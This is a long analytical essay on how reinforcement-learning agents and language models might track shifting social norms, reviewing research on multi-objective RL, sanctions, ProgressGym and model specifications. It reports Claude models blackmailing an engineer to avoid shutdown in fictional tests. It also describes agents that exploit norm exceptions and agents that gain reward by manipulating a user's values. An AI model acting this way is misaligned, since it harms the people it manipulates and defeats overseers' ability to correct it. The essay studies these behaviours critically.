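In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) proposed a method for adapting an agent when the weights on its objectives change. The agent stores its current policy along with that policy's long-run reward for each objective. It then picks the stored policy that scores best under the new weights and continues learning from there. In two tests, one of them on network routing, a small number of policies covered the possible weights well.

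That method kept its estimates in tables, which become impractical for large problems. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) used a single neural network that takes the weights as an input. The network learns from each experience twice, once for the current weights and once for randomly chosen past weights. This helps it learn the new policy without forgetting the old ones.

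They also changed the replay buffer. A standard buffer fills up with experience collected under recent weights, which may be useless once the weights change. Their diverse buffer also keeps older episodes whose outcomes differ widely.

They tested these ideas in a game where a cart mines two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The weights for the value of each ore and the cost of fuel changed either abruptly every 50,000 steps or continuously, moving to a new random target every ten episodes. The table gives the average regret per episode, where lower is better.

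| Method | Abrupt changes, standard buffer | Abrupt changes, diverse buffer | Continuous changes, standard buffer | Continuous changes, diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network that relearns for each new set of weights | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| A stored network for each useful policy | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| One network with weights as an input | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |

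The stored networks did well when they had 50,000 steps to learn each policy, but badly when the weights kept changing. The network that took the weights as an input did well in both cases. With abrupt changes and the diverse buffer, its regret fell to 0.068 over the last 250,000 steps, so most of its regret came from first learning the game, and later changes of weights added little.

Giving a network the weights as input is not enough. Another network had the same input but learned only a single combined estimate and trained only on randomly chosen past weights. With abrupt changes and a standard buffer, its regret was 0.338, slightly worse than relearning each time.

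More recent work also treats preferences as changeable. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when energy is abundant and carefully when it is limited. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* adds the preferences to the state and models how they change. Such an agent could plan for a predictable shift in social norms, unlike the agent Hibbard proposed.

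Most of these methods assume that the total is a weighted sum, so they can't express some of the limits discussed earlier, such as allowing shortages on at most 10% of evenings. Someone also has to choose the weights, and the effect of changing them can be hard to predict. In the example above, raising the weight on fairness from 0.40 to 0.65 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.65 to 0.70 halves the draw.

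### Preferences that depend on the context

People may also want different trade-offs in different situations. A household might put inclusiveness first in summer but affordability in winter, when heating is expensive. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, another chapter of Chaput's thesis, extends QSOM to handle such preferences. With the extended algorithm, QSOM-MORL, users choose between actions instead of setting weights.

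The algorithm works in two phases. In the first, five agents explore the grid and receive a separate reward from each of the four AJAR judges. One agent gives all four values equal weight, while each of the others gives one value a weight of 0.9. The algorithm then freezes what they have learned and combines it in a new agent.

In the second phase, the new agent considers every action that no other action beats on all values. The user has set a threshold for each value, such as 80% of the highest achievable long-run reward. If any actions meet every threshold, the agent takes the one with the highest total. If none do, the agent treats the situation as a dilemma and asks the user to choose.

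The user also sets a lower and an upper limit for each observation to define when the same choice should apply again. For instance, the choice might apply between midnight and 6 a.m. when the battery is less than half full. The agent then makes that choice in any later dilemma within those limits.

Chaput tested this as the only user, over 10,000 steps. All 10,000 situations were dilemmas, probably because the thresholds were too high, yet the agent asked only 42 questions, frequently until about step 50 and sporadically afterwards. An earlier version, which grouped situations automatically, would have needed 1,826 questions. The program also removed near-identical actions, which left two to six options per question instead of 8 to 25. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin later published a version of this work as *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*.

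Asking so few questions is convenient for the user, but it could delay adaptation. If the user's values change at step 5,000, most situations already have a stored choice, so the agent keeps applying the old one without asking. The user has to notice this and then revise the choice, but the prototype's interface does not support revisions. A seasonal preference is also hard to express because the agent does not observe the date. The user would have to rely on a proxy, such as the amount of energy available.

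Chaput acknowledges a more serious limitation. The agent stops learning after the first phase, so it can't adapt if the grid changes or if someone edits a judge. Chaput suggests repeating the first phase regularly or letting the agent learn during use. Either approach could change the available actions, so a stored choice might refer to an action that no longer exists. Storing a rule such as "choose the action that is best for comfort" would avoid this problem.

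### A value nobody foresaw

New weights can't introduce a value the agent has never learned about. Suppose an agent has learned to estimate comfort and fairness, and the residents it serves now also care about clean energy. The agent has no estimate of clean energy to multiply by a new weight. If a windy hour and a still hour are equally good for comfort and fairness, no weights on those two values can make the agent prefer the windy one.

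The agent may also have discarded the policy it now needs. For example, waiting until midnight to draw energy might score 0.65 for comfort and 0.75 for fairness. Drawing 2 kWh immediately scores higher on both, at 0.7 and 0.8, so an agent that stores only the best policies would drop the midnight draw. But if all the energy at midnight comes from wind, the midnight draw scores 1.0 for clean energy. With a weight of 0.5 on each value, its total is 1.20, compared with 1.00 for drawing 2 kWh immediately and 1.15 for the best of the original draws, 1 kWh.

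*Intrinsically Motivated Hierarchical Policy Learning in Multi-objective Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that multi-objective methods usually assume that the number and types of objectives stay the same after training. If they change, the agent may have to retrain from scratch. Several methods are designed to avoid this.

One option is to learn the new value from old records. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) suggests keeping an archive of the agent's experience, which the agent can use to learn a new objective without acting in the real environment. Like rescoring a replay buffer, this works only if the agent recorded the relevant information. The archive also needs enough examples of the actions that have become important.

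Another approach is to extend the network. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (2024) presents CORe3, which adds a new output to the agent's network for each new objective. The agent also learns to predict the rewards for earlier objectives, so it can keep practising them after the real rewards stop. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, reports that agents in the experiments learned new objectives and still performed well on the old ones. If a society has abandoned a value, however, that value's weight must be set to zero, or the agent will keep pursuing it.

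*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) gives each objective its own policy. At regular intervals, every policy submits a bid, and the highest bidder controls the agent for the next few steps. A penalty on bids discourages policies from bidding high when they have little to gain. When an objective appears or disappears, the system adds or removes a policy. In the main example, a robot feeds cats in a shelter, and each new request gets a copy of the same trained policy.

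The agent can respond immediately because all its objectives are of the same kind, in this case reaching a particular cat. On the energy grid, the method might suit a neighbourhood that starts to consider households on the next street, since they have the same kind of need. It would not suit a new kind of value, such as clean energy, for which no trained policy exists. The agent also follows only one objective at a time. If a comfort policy would draw 3 kWh and a fairness policy 1 kWh, the agent might never choose the compromise of 2 kWh.

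With judging agents, a designer can add clean energy as a value by writing a new judge, if there is a way to measure where the energy comes from. The learning agents need no new component, because they still receive a single reward. But they have to learn by trial and error which actions the new judge scores highly, and may act badly in the meantime.

### Supervising agents with π-NoCCHIO

Building argument graphs by hand takes a lot of work. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), addresses this and builds on AJAR, which Alcaraz helped to develop. The proposed system, π-NoCCHIO, combines a reinforcement learning agent with advisors that represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. The advisors use arguments to determine whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument may create an exception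 to the norm, and another may cancel that exception.

AJAR scores how well an action serves a moral value, whereas π-NoCCHIO focuses on whether the agent complies with norms, such as a ban on speeding. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments and the attacks between them from data. This could make the advisors easier to update when norms change, though it would still require data that reflect the new norms.

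Alcaraz also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms in a way their designers did not intend. This can happen when an agent can create the exception that releases it from a norm. In the AJAR example above, a recent shortage excuses a household that consumes more than average, so an agent could learn to go without energy for a few hours and then draw heavily. Alcaraz proposes and tests ways to reduce norm avoidance. A designer could also add an argument that removes the excuse when the agent caused its own shortage, but would first have to notice this behaviour.

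## How agents can learn what the current norms are

Judging agents and adjustable weights let a person who notices a shift in norms edit the reward. If nobody does, the agent has to learn about the shift from what people do, say or write. For example, it might notice that neighbours have begun to complain about heavy draws, or that residents answer its questions differently from last year.

All such evidence arrives late and gives a distorted picture of the norms. It is also hard to judge how well agents can use it, because most of the experiments test only whether agents can learn a norm that stays fixed.

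### Punishment for breaking a taboo

A sanction is a punishment, such as a complaint or a fine, for conduct that people disapprove of. It lowers the agent's reward, so the agent can learn from it without having any concept of a norm.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested this in a simulated world where eight agents at a time collected berries of 24 colours. Each berry earned 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. An agent that ate a poisonous berry earned only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99, so a loss 100 steps away counts for only about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent may also have eaten many other berries in the meantime, which makes it hard to learn which one did the harm.

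Agents could punish one another with a beam. The user lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever punished it received 35 points, a net gain of 15. Populations without the taboo never learned to avoid the berry. Populations with the taboo first stopped punishing innocent agents, then became good at punishing offenders, and only then ate fewer of the forbidden berries. Agents therefore learned little from sanctions until enough of them had learned to enforce the taboo.

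Agents avoided poisoning more successfully when a harmless berry was also forbidden, and the group earned more points in the middle stages of training. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), explains that the extra taboo gives agents more practice at enforcing rules. But every justified punishment reduces the group's total score by 20 points, and the group's advantage did not last to the end of training.

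The simulation determined which berries were taboo and never changed them during a run. Köster and colleagues left changing norms to future work. If they had moved the taboo to another berry, enforcement would probably have continued uninterrupted, because agents punish anyone who has changed colour, whatever the reason. Agents would find it harder to notice a lifted taboo, like a lifted ban on large draws, because those that avoid a berry rarely discover that the punishment has stopped.

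### Predicting what the group will punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents worked out for themselves which conduct to punish. Each agent could see all the sanctions in its group and used them to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish a given act. The agent received a bonus for punishing conduct that its classifier labelled as disapproved, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

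In one test, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Berries grew faster the more common their colour was, so everyone gained if the group settled on one colour. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. Groups with classifiers were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more than groups without them. But some settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and sanctions then kept the norm in place. An agent that learns from sanctions therefore learns which norms people enforce, even if few people privately support them.

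The researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million steps, early in training. From then on, the agents could change their behaviour but not their predictions of what the group would disapprove of. In a second test, where agents had to clean up pollution, the group's earnings rose and then quickly fell when the researchers let the classifiers keep learning. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why but suggest two possible causes. Agents may have punished cooperative neighbours by accident while exploring, which taught the classifiers to recommend such punishment. Alternatively, once a kind of bad behaviour had disappeared, the classifiers may have stopped classifying it as wrong because they saw no new examples of it.

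A frozen classifier can't learn that a norm has changed, while one that keeps learning may forget norms that are still in force. Replaying old sanctions during training might prevent this forgetting, but it would also preserve outdated norms. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a database of sanctions could help agents adapt to local customs, such as different driving habits in different cities. They did not test this, or any other case in which a norm changed after the agents had learned it.

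### What sanctions leave unclear

The better people comply with a norm, the less evidence there is that the norm still exists. Suppose a neighbourhood disapproves of heavy draws during a shortage, and every household stops making them. A year without complaints could mean either that people still object to heavy draws or that nobody minds any more. An agent can find out only by drawing heavily itself or by watching a neighbour do so. An agent therefore benefits from seeing others sanctioned. In Vinitsky and colleagues' tests, groups whose agents learned only from the sanctions they witnessed did better than groups without classifiers, but worse than groups whose agents saw every sanction.

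A lack of complaints is also ambiguous when heavy draws are common. Suppose half the residents object to them, but only one in twenty of those who object complains. If one random resident notices a heavy draw, the chance of a complaint is 2.5%. A classifier that labels conduct as disapproved only when punishment is more likely than not would label heavy draws as acceptable.

Vinitsky and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving punishments and missed chances to punish equal total weight in training. Their classifier therefore labels conduct as disapproved if agents punish it more often than they punish conduct in general. This works even when punishment is rare, but if a community becomes more tolerant of everything, the classifier still labels whatever agents punish most as disapproved.

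Some punishments have nothing to do with norms. Agents in these simulations sometimes attacked a rival to get at its berries, and the classifiers counted this as disapproval. People can also change how they punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that societies differ substantially in their metanorms, the informal rules for enforcing norms. If complaints about heavy draws halve, residents may have become more tolerant of the draws or just more reluctant to complain.

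People can remove some of this ambiguity by giving reasons. *Punish and Voice* (2013), which combined simulations with a laboratory game about contributing to a common fund, found that punishment increases cooperation when people also state the norm. An agent that receives only a penalty can't tell whether it drew too much, drew at the wrong hour or used dirty energy. A neighbour can tell it which by writing "you took more than your share".

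### Inferring norms from behaviour

An agent can also watch how people treat one another when nobody is punishing anyone. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, examined how much an agent can learn this way. They simulated 100 individuals who meet in pairs. In each meeting, one individual decides whether to help the other at a loss to itself. Some always help, some never do, and some help only those with a good reputation. A separate learning agent watches between 1 and 1,000 of these meetings, then chooses the rule by which everyone assigns reputations. Under one such rule, stern judging, people earn a good reputation by helping someone good or refusing to help someone bad.

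The agent receives a higher reward when there is more cooperation, so it sets the population's norms rather than discovering them. It still has to infer what people are like from what they do. The population can contain the three strategies in 5,151 different proportions, while a single meeting has only four possible outcomes: help or refusal, towards someone good or bad. Agents that saw one meeting at a time could sustain cooperation only from a narrow range of starting populations. Agents that saw 1,000 meetings at a time could do so from a much wider range, although average cooperation did not rise with every increase in the number of meetings.

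An agent may be unable to tell why people act as they do, however long it watches. If nearly everyone has a good reputation, people who always help behave almost identically to those who help only people with good reputations. On the energy grid, households might draw little power because they care about fairness or because their batteries are full. If the batteries later run down and they draw more, an agent that had attributed the low use to a norm would wrongly conclude that the norm had changed.

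In Pires and colleagues' study, the population changes while the agent learns, because individuals imitate those who do better. This makes the study more realistic than one with fixed neighbours. But the individuals' strategies change in response to a norm the agent chose, so the experiment does not test whether an agent can follow a norm that people changed for their own reasons.

### Rewards that change between generations

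In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) describes agents that revise their own reward functions without any information about people's opinions. The agents are simulated creatures whose reward has seven parts, including eating, reproducing, avoiding pain and collecting coins. Each part has a coefficient, which offspring inherit from their mother. When a mother gives birth, the algorithm compares the reward she has accumulated from each part with the amount expected at her age. She passes on a higher coefficient if she has accumulated more than expected and a lower one if she has accumulated less, except for pain, whose coefficient never changes.

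The coins were useless, but the creatures started with a reward for collecting them. Bailey then raised the supply from 10 to as many as 150 coins every ten seconds, so that a creature could spend its life collecting coins and neglect food and reproduction. Suppose one mother collects more coins than expected and has one offspring, while another collects fewer and has three. The next generation has three members that value coins less and one that values them more. Bailey reports that the population abandoned the harmful behaviour and also responded appropriately to new items that helped or harmed it.

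The creatures' rewards changed after the creatures had learned them, without an experimenter rewriting them, unlike the norms in the sanction experiments. But the creatures learned only what helped them survive and reproduce. A norm such as leaving energy for a weaker neighbour could die out even if everyone approved of it. The process is also slow, because the coefficients change only at births. Household agents do not reproduce, so a designer who used this method would have to decide which agents to copy. If that decision depended on residents' approval, the designer would again need evidence of what they approve of.

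### Texts from different periods

Texts describe even norms that people no longer break, so an agent can learn about a taboo without violating it or waiting for someone else to do so. Some researchers have trained models on children's stories and used the models to steer agents towards normal conduct. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that such stories may contain outdated norms, since even stories written ten years ago can reflect parenting habits that are now out of fashion. A large collection of texts always contains more older writing than writing from the last few months.

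If the texts have dates, however, the older ones can show how norms have changed. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, used 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 to train language models for each of nine centuries. These models stand in for the people of their time. A separate AI model sees which of two answers the people of each century prefer, and trains on those preferences. The researchers set it three tasks:

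- **Follow:** match the values of the present century.
- **Predict:** come as close as possible to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** help people's values develop as they did historically, although people now also learn from the AI model's answers.

To compare the models' values, the researchers asked each model thousands of moral questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers. The score is the similarity between two such summaries, added up over the centuries.

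The simplest method, lifelong alignment, trains the AI model on the present century's preferences and repeats this every century. Extrapolative methods train it on a forecast instead. A preference for answer A counts as +1 and a preference for answer B as −1. The first-order method doubles the present value and subtracts the previous one. If people have just switched from B to A, the forecast is 2 − (−1) = 3, and the method includes that comparison three times in the training data. If they preferred A in both centuries, the forecast is 1. The method therefore gives extra weight to recent changes but never predicts that people will change their minds.

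The second-order method fits a curve to the last three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead. Suppose preferring A is scored as 1 and preferring B as −1. If people preferred B, then A, then A again, the forecast is 3 × (−1) − 8 × 1 + 6 × 1 = −5, a strong return to B even though people preferred A in both of the last two centuries. These weights follow from the theorem in Qiu and colleagues' appendix. The definition in their main text would give lower-order forecasts that never predict a reversal.

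The table shows the scores for two common ways of training on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the AI model to maximise that reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the AI model directly on the comparisons between answers. Where the researchers tested both continuing from the previous century's model and starting afresh, the table shows the better score.

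| Method | Follow (maximum 8): DPO / RLHF | Predict (maximum 45): DPO / RLHF | Coevolve (maximum 45): DPO / RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.0 / 4.3 | 31.7 / 23.3 | 36.7 / 38.6 |
| First-order forecast | 6.9 / 6.2 | 31.3 / 27.2 | 36.5 / failed |
| Second-order forecast | 6.7 / 6.8 | 30.1 / 29.5 | 39.0 / failed |

Forecasting brought no clear benefit. With DPO, training on present preferences did slightly better, even on the task that rewards prediction. With RLHF, forecasting scored higher on two tasks, but partly because repeated training sometimes left the AI model unable to follow instructions, and each such failure scored zero on those tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

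One weakness of the forecasts is that they use only which answer most people prefer, not the size of the majority. Suppose support for B falls from 90% to 75% to 60% in successive centuries. The method records −1 all three times and predicts no change. A straight line through the percentages would predict 45% in the next century, which would give A a majority.

Unlike the experiments on sanctions, ProgressGym changes the norms after the AI model has learned them. But the published scores don't include a model that was never updated, for comparison. Such a model might also have scored well, because the nine stand-ins gave very similar answers to some moral questions.

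The stand-ins are also weak. All of them started from Llama 3, a modern language model. When a user asked the 13th-century model how God and the king were related, the reply was that kings are "often considered" appointed by God "in many monarchies", which sounds more like an encyclopaedia than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models are limited in how well they reflect historical values, and they later trained a second set to improve on this. Nearly all the texts are in English, and they come from people who could write and whose work survived. The test moves in steps of a century, so it can't show how an AI model would handle a shift that takes five years.

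### Asking people directly

In practice, developers collect preferences from living people. By asking people instead of waiting for sanctions, an agent can learn about actions it no longer takes. A household agent could ask residents every month whether a heavy draw would be acceptable, and learn that a norm had relaxed without making a heavy draw to find out. Anonymous answers might also reveal views that people hide from their neighbours.

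How soon the agent detects a shift depends on how it uses older answers. If it keeps only recent ones, it detects the shift sooner but has fewer answers to average, as with a sliding window of rewards.

The answers also represent only the people who give them. If mostly young residents reply, the agent may detect a shift that older residents have not accepted. A change in who responds can also look like a change in norms when nobody has changed their mind. Asking the same people repeatedly would avoid this mistake, but it would miss changes that happen as older residents leave and younger ones arrive.

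### Revising written principles

The developer of a language model can also write the model's norms in a document and train the model to follow them. When the norms change, the developer revises the document, has people or another model judge answers against it, and trains the model towards the answers that fit best. This resembles editing a judging agent, but the model has to learn how general statements apply to situations the document does not mention.

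OpenAI will keep updating its document, the Model Spec, in response to feedback and lessons from serving users around the world, according to the October 2025 version reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*. One revision, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, explicitly embraced intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. The revision also explained how the model should balance users' autonomy with precautions against harm, and made a warm, empathetic and helpful style the default.

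Such a document gives a model a clear statement of the norms, including ones that people never enforce, but the norms are those its developer has chosen. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a public framework for how models should behave, and the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". When society's norms shift, the company still has to notice, decide to revise the text and train the model on the revision before the model's behavior changes.

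General principles may need fewer revisions than detailed rules. If people come to see a certain joke as cruel, for example, a model trained to be empathetic could stop telling it without a new rule. But the model would still need recent texts or feedback to learn that opinions had changed.

Some methods avoid training, which can be the slowest step. *Align on the Fly* (2023) describes a system that stores rules outside the model and supplies the relevant ones when the model answers. A developer's change to a rule can then take effect immediately, provided the system finds the rule when it applies and the model follows it.

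### Does the training carry over?

Revising a document is useful only if the training changes behavior in situations that the training examples do not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* by testing Anthropic's older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Explaining the reasons for good conduct worked better than demonstrating it. According to the summary in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

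Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on examples of advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. Although the model itself faced no dilemma in these examples, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that 3 million tokens of these examples achieved as much as 84 million tokens of examples resembling the test. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process. Training on the examples resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped.

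These results suggest that a developer who revises a principle should also revise the explanation behind it. But one good result on fictional dilemmas does not show that principles carry over in general. Later training may also weaken what a model has learned. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that it did not test whether its improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

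Narrow training is a particular problem when norms change, because the old norm can survive wherever the new training has no effect. Suppose a developer trained a model to keep users' energy data private, and people later decide that neighbours should share such data during shortages. If the new training examples are all conversations, the model might explain the new norm correctly in a chat and still withhold the data when it manages a grid. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good conduct spreads to new situations, but a revised norm must also replace the old behaviour. To test that, a developer would have to reverse a principle the model has already learned, then look for the old behaviour in tasks that the new examples did not include.

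## Whether agents should follow shifts in mores, and how fast

The case for following shifts in mores is that a long-lived system acts among people whose mores change. If the system stays fixed, it will eventually violate norms that the people around it accept. It should not do that, so it should adapt.

The first steps hold only with qualifications. If cultural values take generations to change, as Hofstede estimated, they may not shift much during a heating controller's ten-year life, although narrower norms can change faster. A fixed agent breaks a new norm only if the shift changes which action is best, and much of the gradual shift in the divided neighbourhood left the best draw unchanged. The last step, that an agent should not violate accepted norms, is a moral claim and the most disputed part.

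The argument also leaves out one cost of staying fixed, which is that an outdated agent can hold people back. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people's values move towards those that suit current conditions at a rate w, and towards their AI assistant's estimate of their values at a rate α. The assistant updates its estimate at a rate λ. If conditions drift steadily, people's values trail them by

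(α + λ) / (λ × w) steps

At the default rates of w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, people trail by 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, they trail by 220. After a sudden shift, the same equations imply that people without an assistant close half the gap in about 14 steps and people with one in about 25. With an assistant five times as influential, they need about 80.

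The delay can also slow the norms themselves, because people's values shape their institutions. If institutions respond to those values at a rate of 0.05, norms move at half the pace of outside change when nobody has an assistant and at one-third the pace of outside change when everybody does.

These results depend on part of what the argument has to prove, because the model uses current conditions as the standard for good values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful drift from harmful drift, such as the erosion of human rights protections. When drift is harmful, an assistant that anchors people to older values might protect them.

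### Accepted norms can be wrong

If a neighbourhood came to accept that tenants who owe rent can go without heating during shortages, an agent that follows mores would learn to withhold heating from them. Wide acceptance would not make this right.

Freezing the agent doesn't solve the problem, because a frozen agent still follows the mores of the year its designers trained it, and those may be worse than later ones. The objection is therefore a reason not to follow every shift, but it doesn't settle which shifts an agent should follow.

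One reply is to set fixed limits that adjustable norms cannot override. The agent could learn a new balance between comfort and fairness, for example, but never let a neighbour's home fall below 12 °C. This would protect the tenants, but someone has to choose the limits, and designers in earlier centuries would have chosen some that we now find abhorrent. The reply is most convincing for a few limits on severe harm that people with very different values already accept.

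Another reply is to follow what people think after deliberation instead of what they say at the moment. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral Change or Noise?* that momentary answers can be unstable. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks, and repeated six of the choices in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated choice changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to consider fewer factors over the sessions, and others seemed to change at random.

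Random changes in people's answers matter less for an agent that follows a society's mores than for an assistant that follows one person. Suppose 60% of residents object to heavy draws, and each resident gives the opposite answer 15% of the time by chance. A large poll would find 57% objecting both this month and next, so the noise would not look like a shift. A shocking news story is more dangerous because it can move many people in the same direction at once.

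Waiting until a new opinion has survived some discussion would filter out such moods but also delay the response to real change. A settled opinion isn't necessarily a better one, either. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell from people's choices alone why they changed their minds. Someone who considers fewer factors in the fifth session may have worked out which ones matter, or may just be tired.

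### Agents that gain by changing people's values

An agent rewarded for people's approval can score well by doing what they already approve of or by persuading them to approve of something else. If a shift in mores changes what an agent is rewarded for, an agent that can cause the shift can choose its own reward.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalised this problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. This adds a person's cognitive state, θ, to the usual elements. θ covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that determine how the person scores each action, and the agent's actions can change both θ and the outside world.

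In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals for showing them at every step are as follows.

| Number of steps | Scored by Bob's views at each step | Scored by Bob's initial views | Scored by Bob's final views |
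|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If the standard is Bob's views at each step, changing him is worthwhile from the third step. It is worthwhile at once by his final views, and never by his initial views. Adding the season to the state let a household agent identify the best action, but adding θ doesn't help here, because even exact knowledge of Bob's views at every moment doesn't determine which of them should be the standard.

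Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what the agent should maximise.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The agent has even more to gain from changing people |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The agent locks in early views, even if the person later rejects them |
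| Natural shifts | The views the person would have had without the agent | The agent can't help people improve on those views, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, if views develop as they would without the agent | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | The agent ignores long-term harm and is less capable |
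| Privileged reward | One set of views the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the agent may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the agent worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Maximising Bob's initial reward keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, even though it may look like the safest choice. It can also make people unhappy. In another example, Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life, and an agent that maximises his initial reward talks him into it and keeps him there. Hibbard's proposal, in which an agent judges all futures by the values people hold at its latest update, has a similar weakness. Regular updates may not help, since a person whose views the agent has locked in will express them again.

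All eight notions failed in at least one example, either by allowing unwanted influence or by being too cautious to be useful. One failure is enough to show that a notion isn't safe everywhere, but these tiny examples don't show how often real systems would fail. Several notions also need a baseline of inaction, which is hard to define for an agent that already runs part of a grid.

Carroll and colleagues think the model could extend to a society's changing norms. A single household's agent could hardly shift those norms, but millions of copies of one assistant might. The risk also depends on the reward, since a household agent can gain by persuading residents if it is rewarded for their approval, but not if its reward follows a script. A designer could reduce this incentive by asking for approval from people the agent never deals with.

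Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that designers should govern how preferences change instead of looking for one set of preferences to satisfy. They point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, so a ban on all influence would be too strict. They would accept influence that people endorse on reflection, that has a sound basis in knowledge and that stays within limits on manipulation. Endorsement alone would not protect Bob, who is happy with his new views. Requiring a sound basis would protect him, but someone has to judge what counts as sound, which again means choosing between his old and new views.

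Tomašev and colleagues suggest an assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values no longer suit current conditions. In their simulation, this worked only if the assistant also updated its estimate of the user's values faster. Otherwise, the estimate stayed near the old values, and the assistant later pulled the user back towards them. Following people closely also limits influence in their model, because an assistant whose estimate matches its user's values doesn't pull the user away from them. But these assistants don't plan to win approval, so the result doesn't address the objection about agents that do. ProgressGym's "coevolve" task, in which people learn from the AI model they are training, would be a natural place to test such agents.

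### Easily retaught, easily mistaught

An agent that picks up new norms quickly will also pick up bad ones quickly. Brennan and colleagues studied how long good conduct survives when later training rewards only completing tasks. In their model, many copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two actions each time, and only the copies that took it produce new copies.

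The learned policy keeps a count of past rewards. If the environment has rewarded the task k times in n encounters with a situation, the share of copies that choose the task is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose people have rewarded only good conduct in some situation, and further training then rewards only success at the task. The table shows how long the good conduct lasts.

| Lessons in good conduct | Contrary lessons until half the copies break the rule | Contrary lessons until a monitored copy has probably broken it |
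|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Experience therefore does much more to preserve the general tendency than to prevent the first violation. With 100 monitored copies instead of one, the first violation comes at about the fourth contrary lesson, even after 1,000 earlier lessons.

An agent that gives more weight to recent lessons loses most of this protection. If each lesson moves it 10% of the way towards the latest reward, seven contrary lessons are enough to reverse any amount of good training. At 60%, the learning rate of QSOM's Q-table, one contrary lesson is enough.

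But the count preserves bad conduct just as well. Suppose people have approved of heavy draws 1,000 times and then come to see them as unfair. After 100 complaints, the agent would still choose a heavy draw 91% of the time. Reducing this to half would take about 1,000 complaints, or nearly three years at one a day. The count doesn't measure which norm is better, so any memory long enough to preserve good norms also delays the correction of bad ones.

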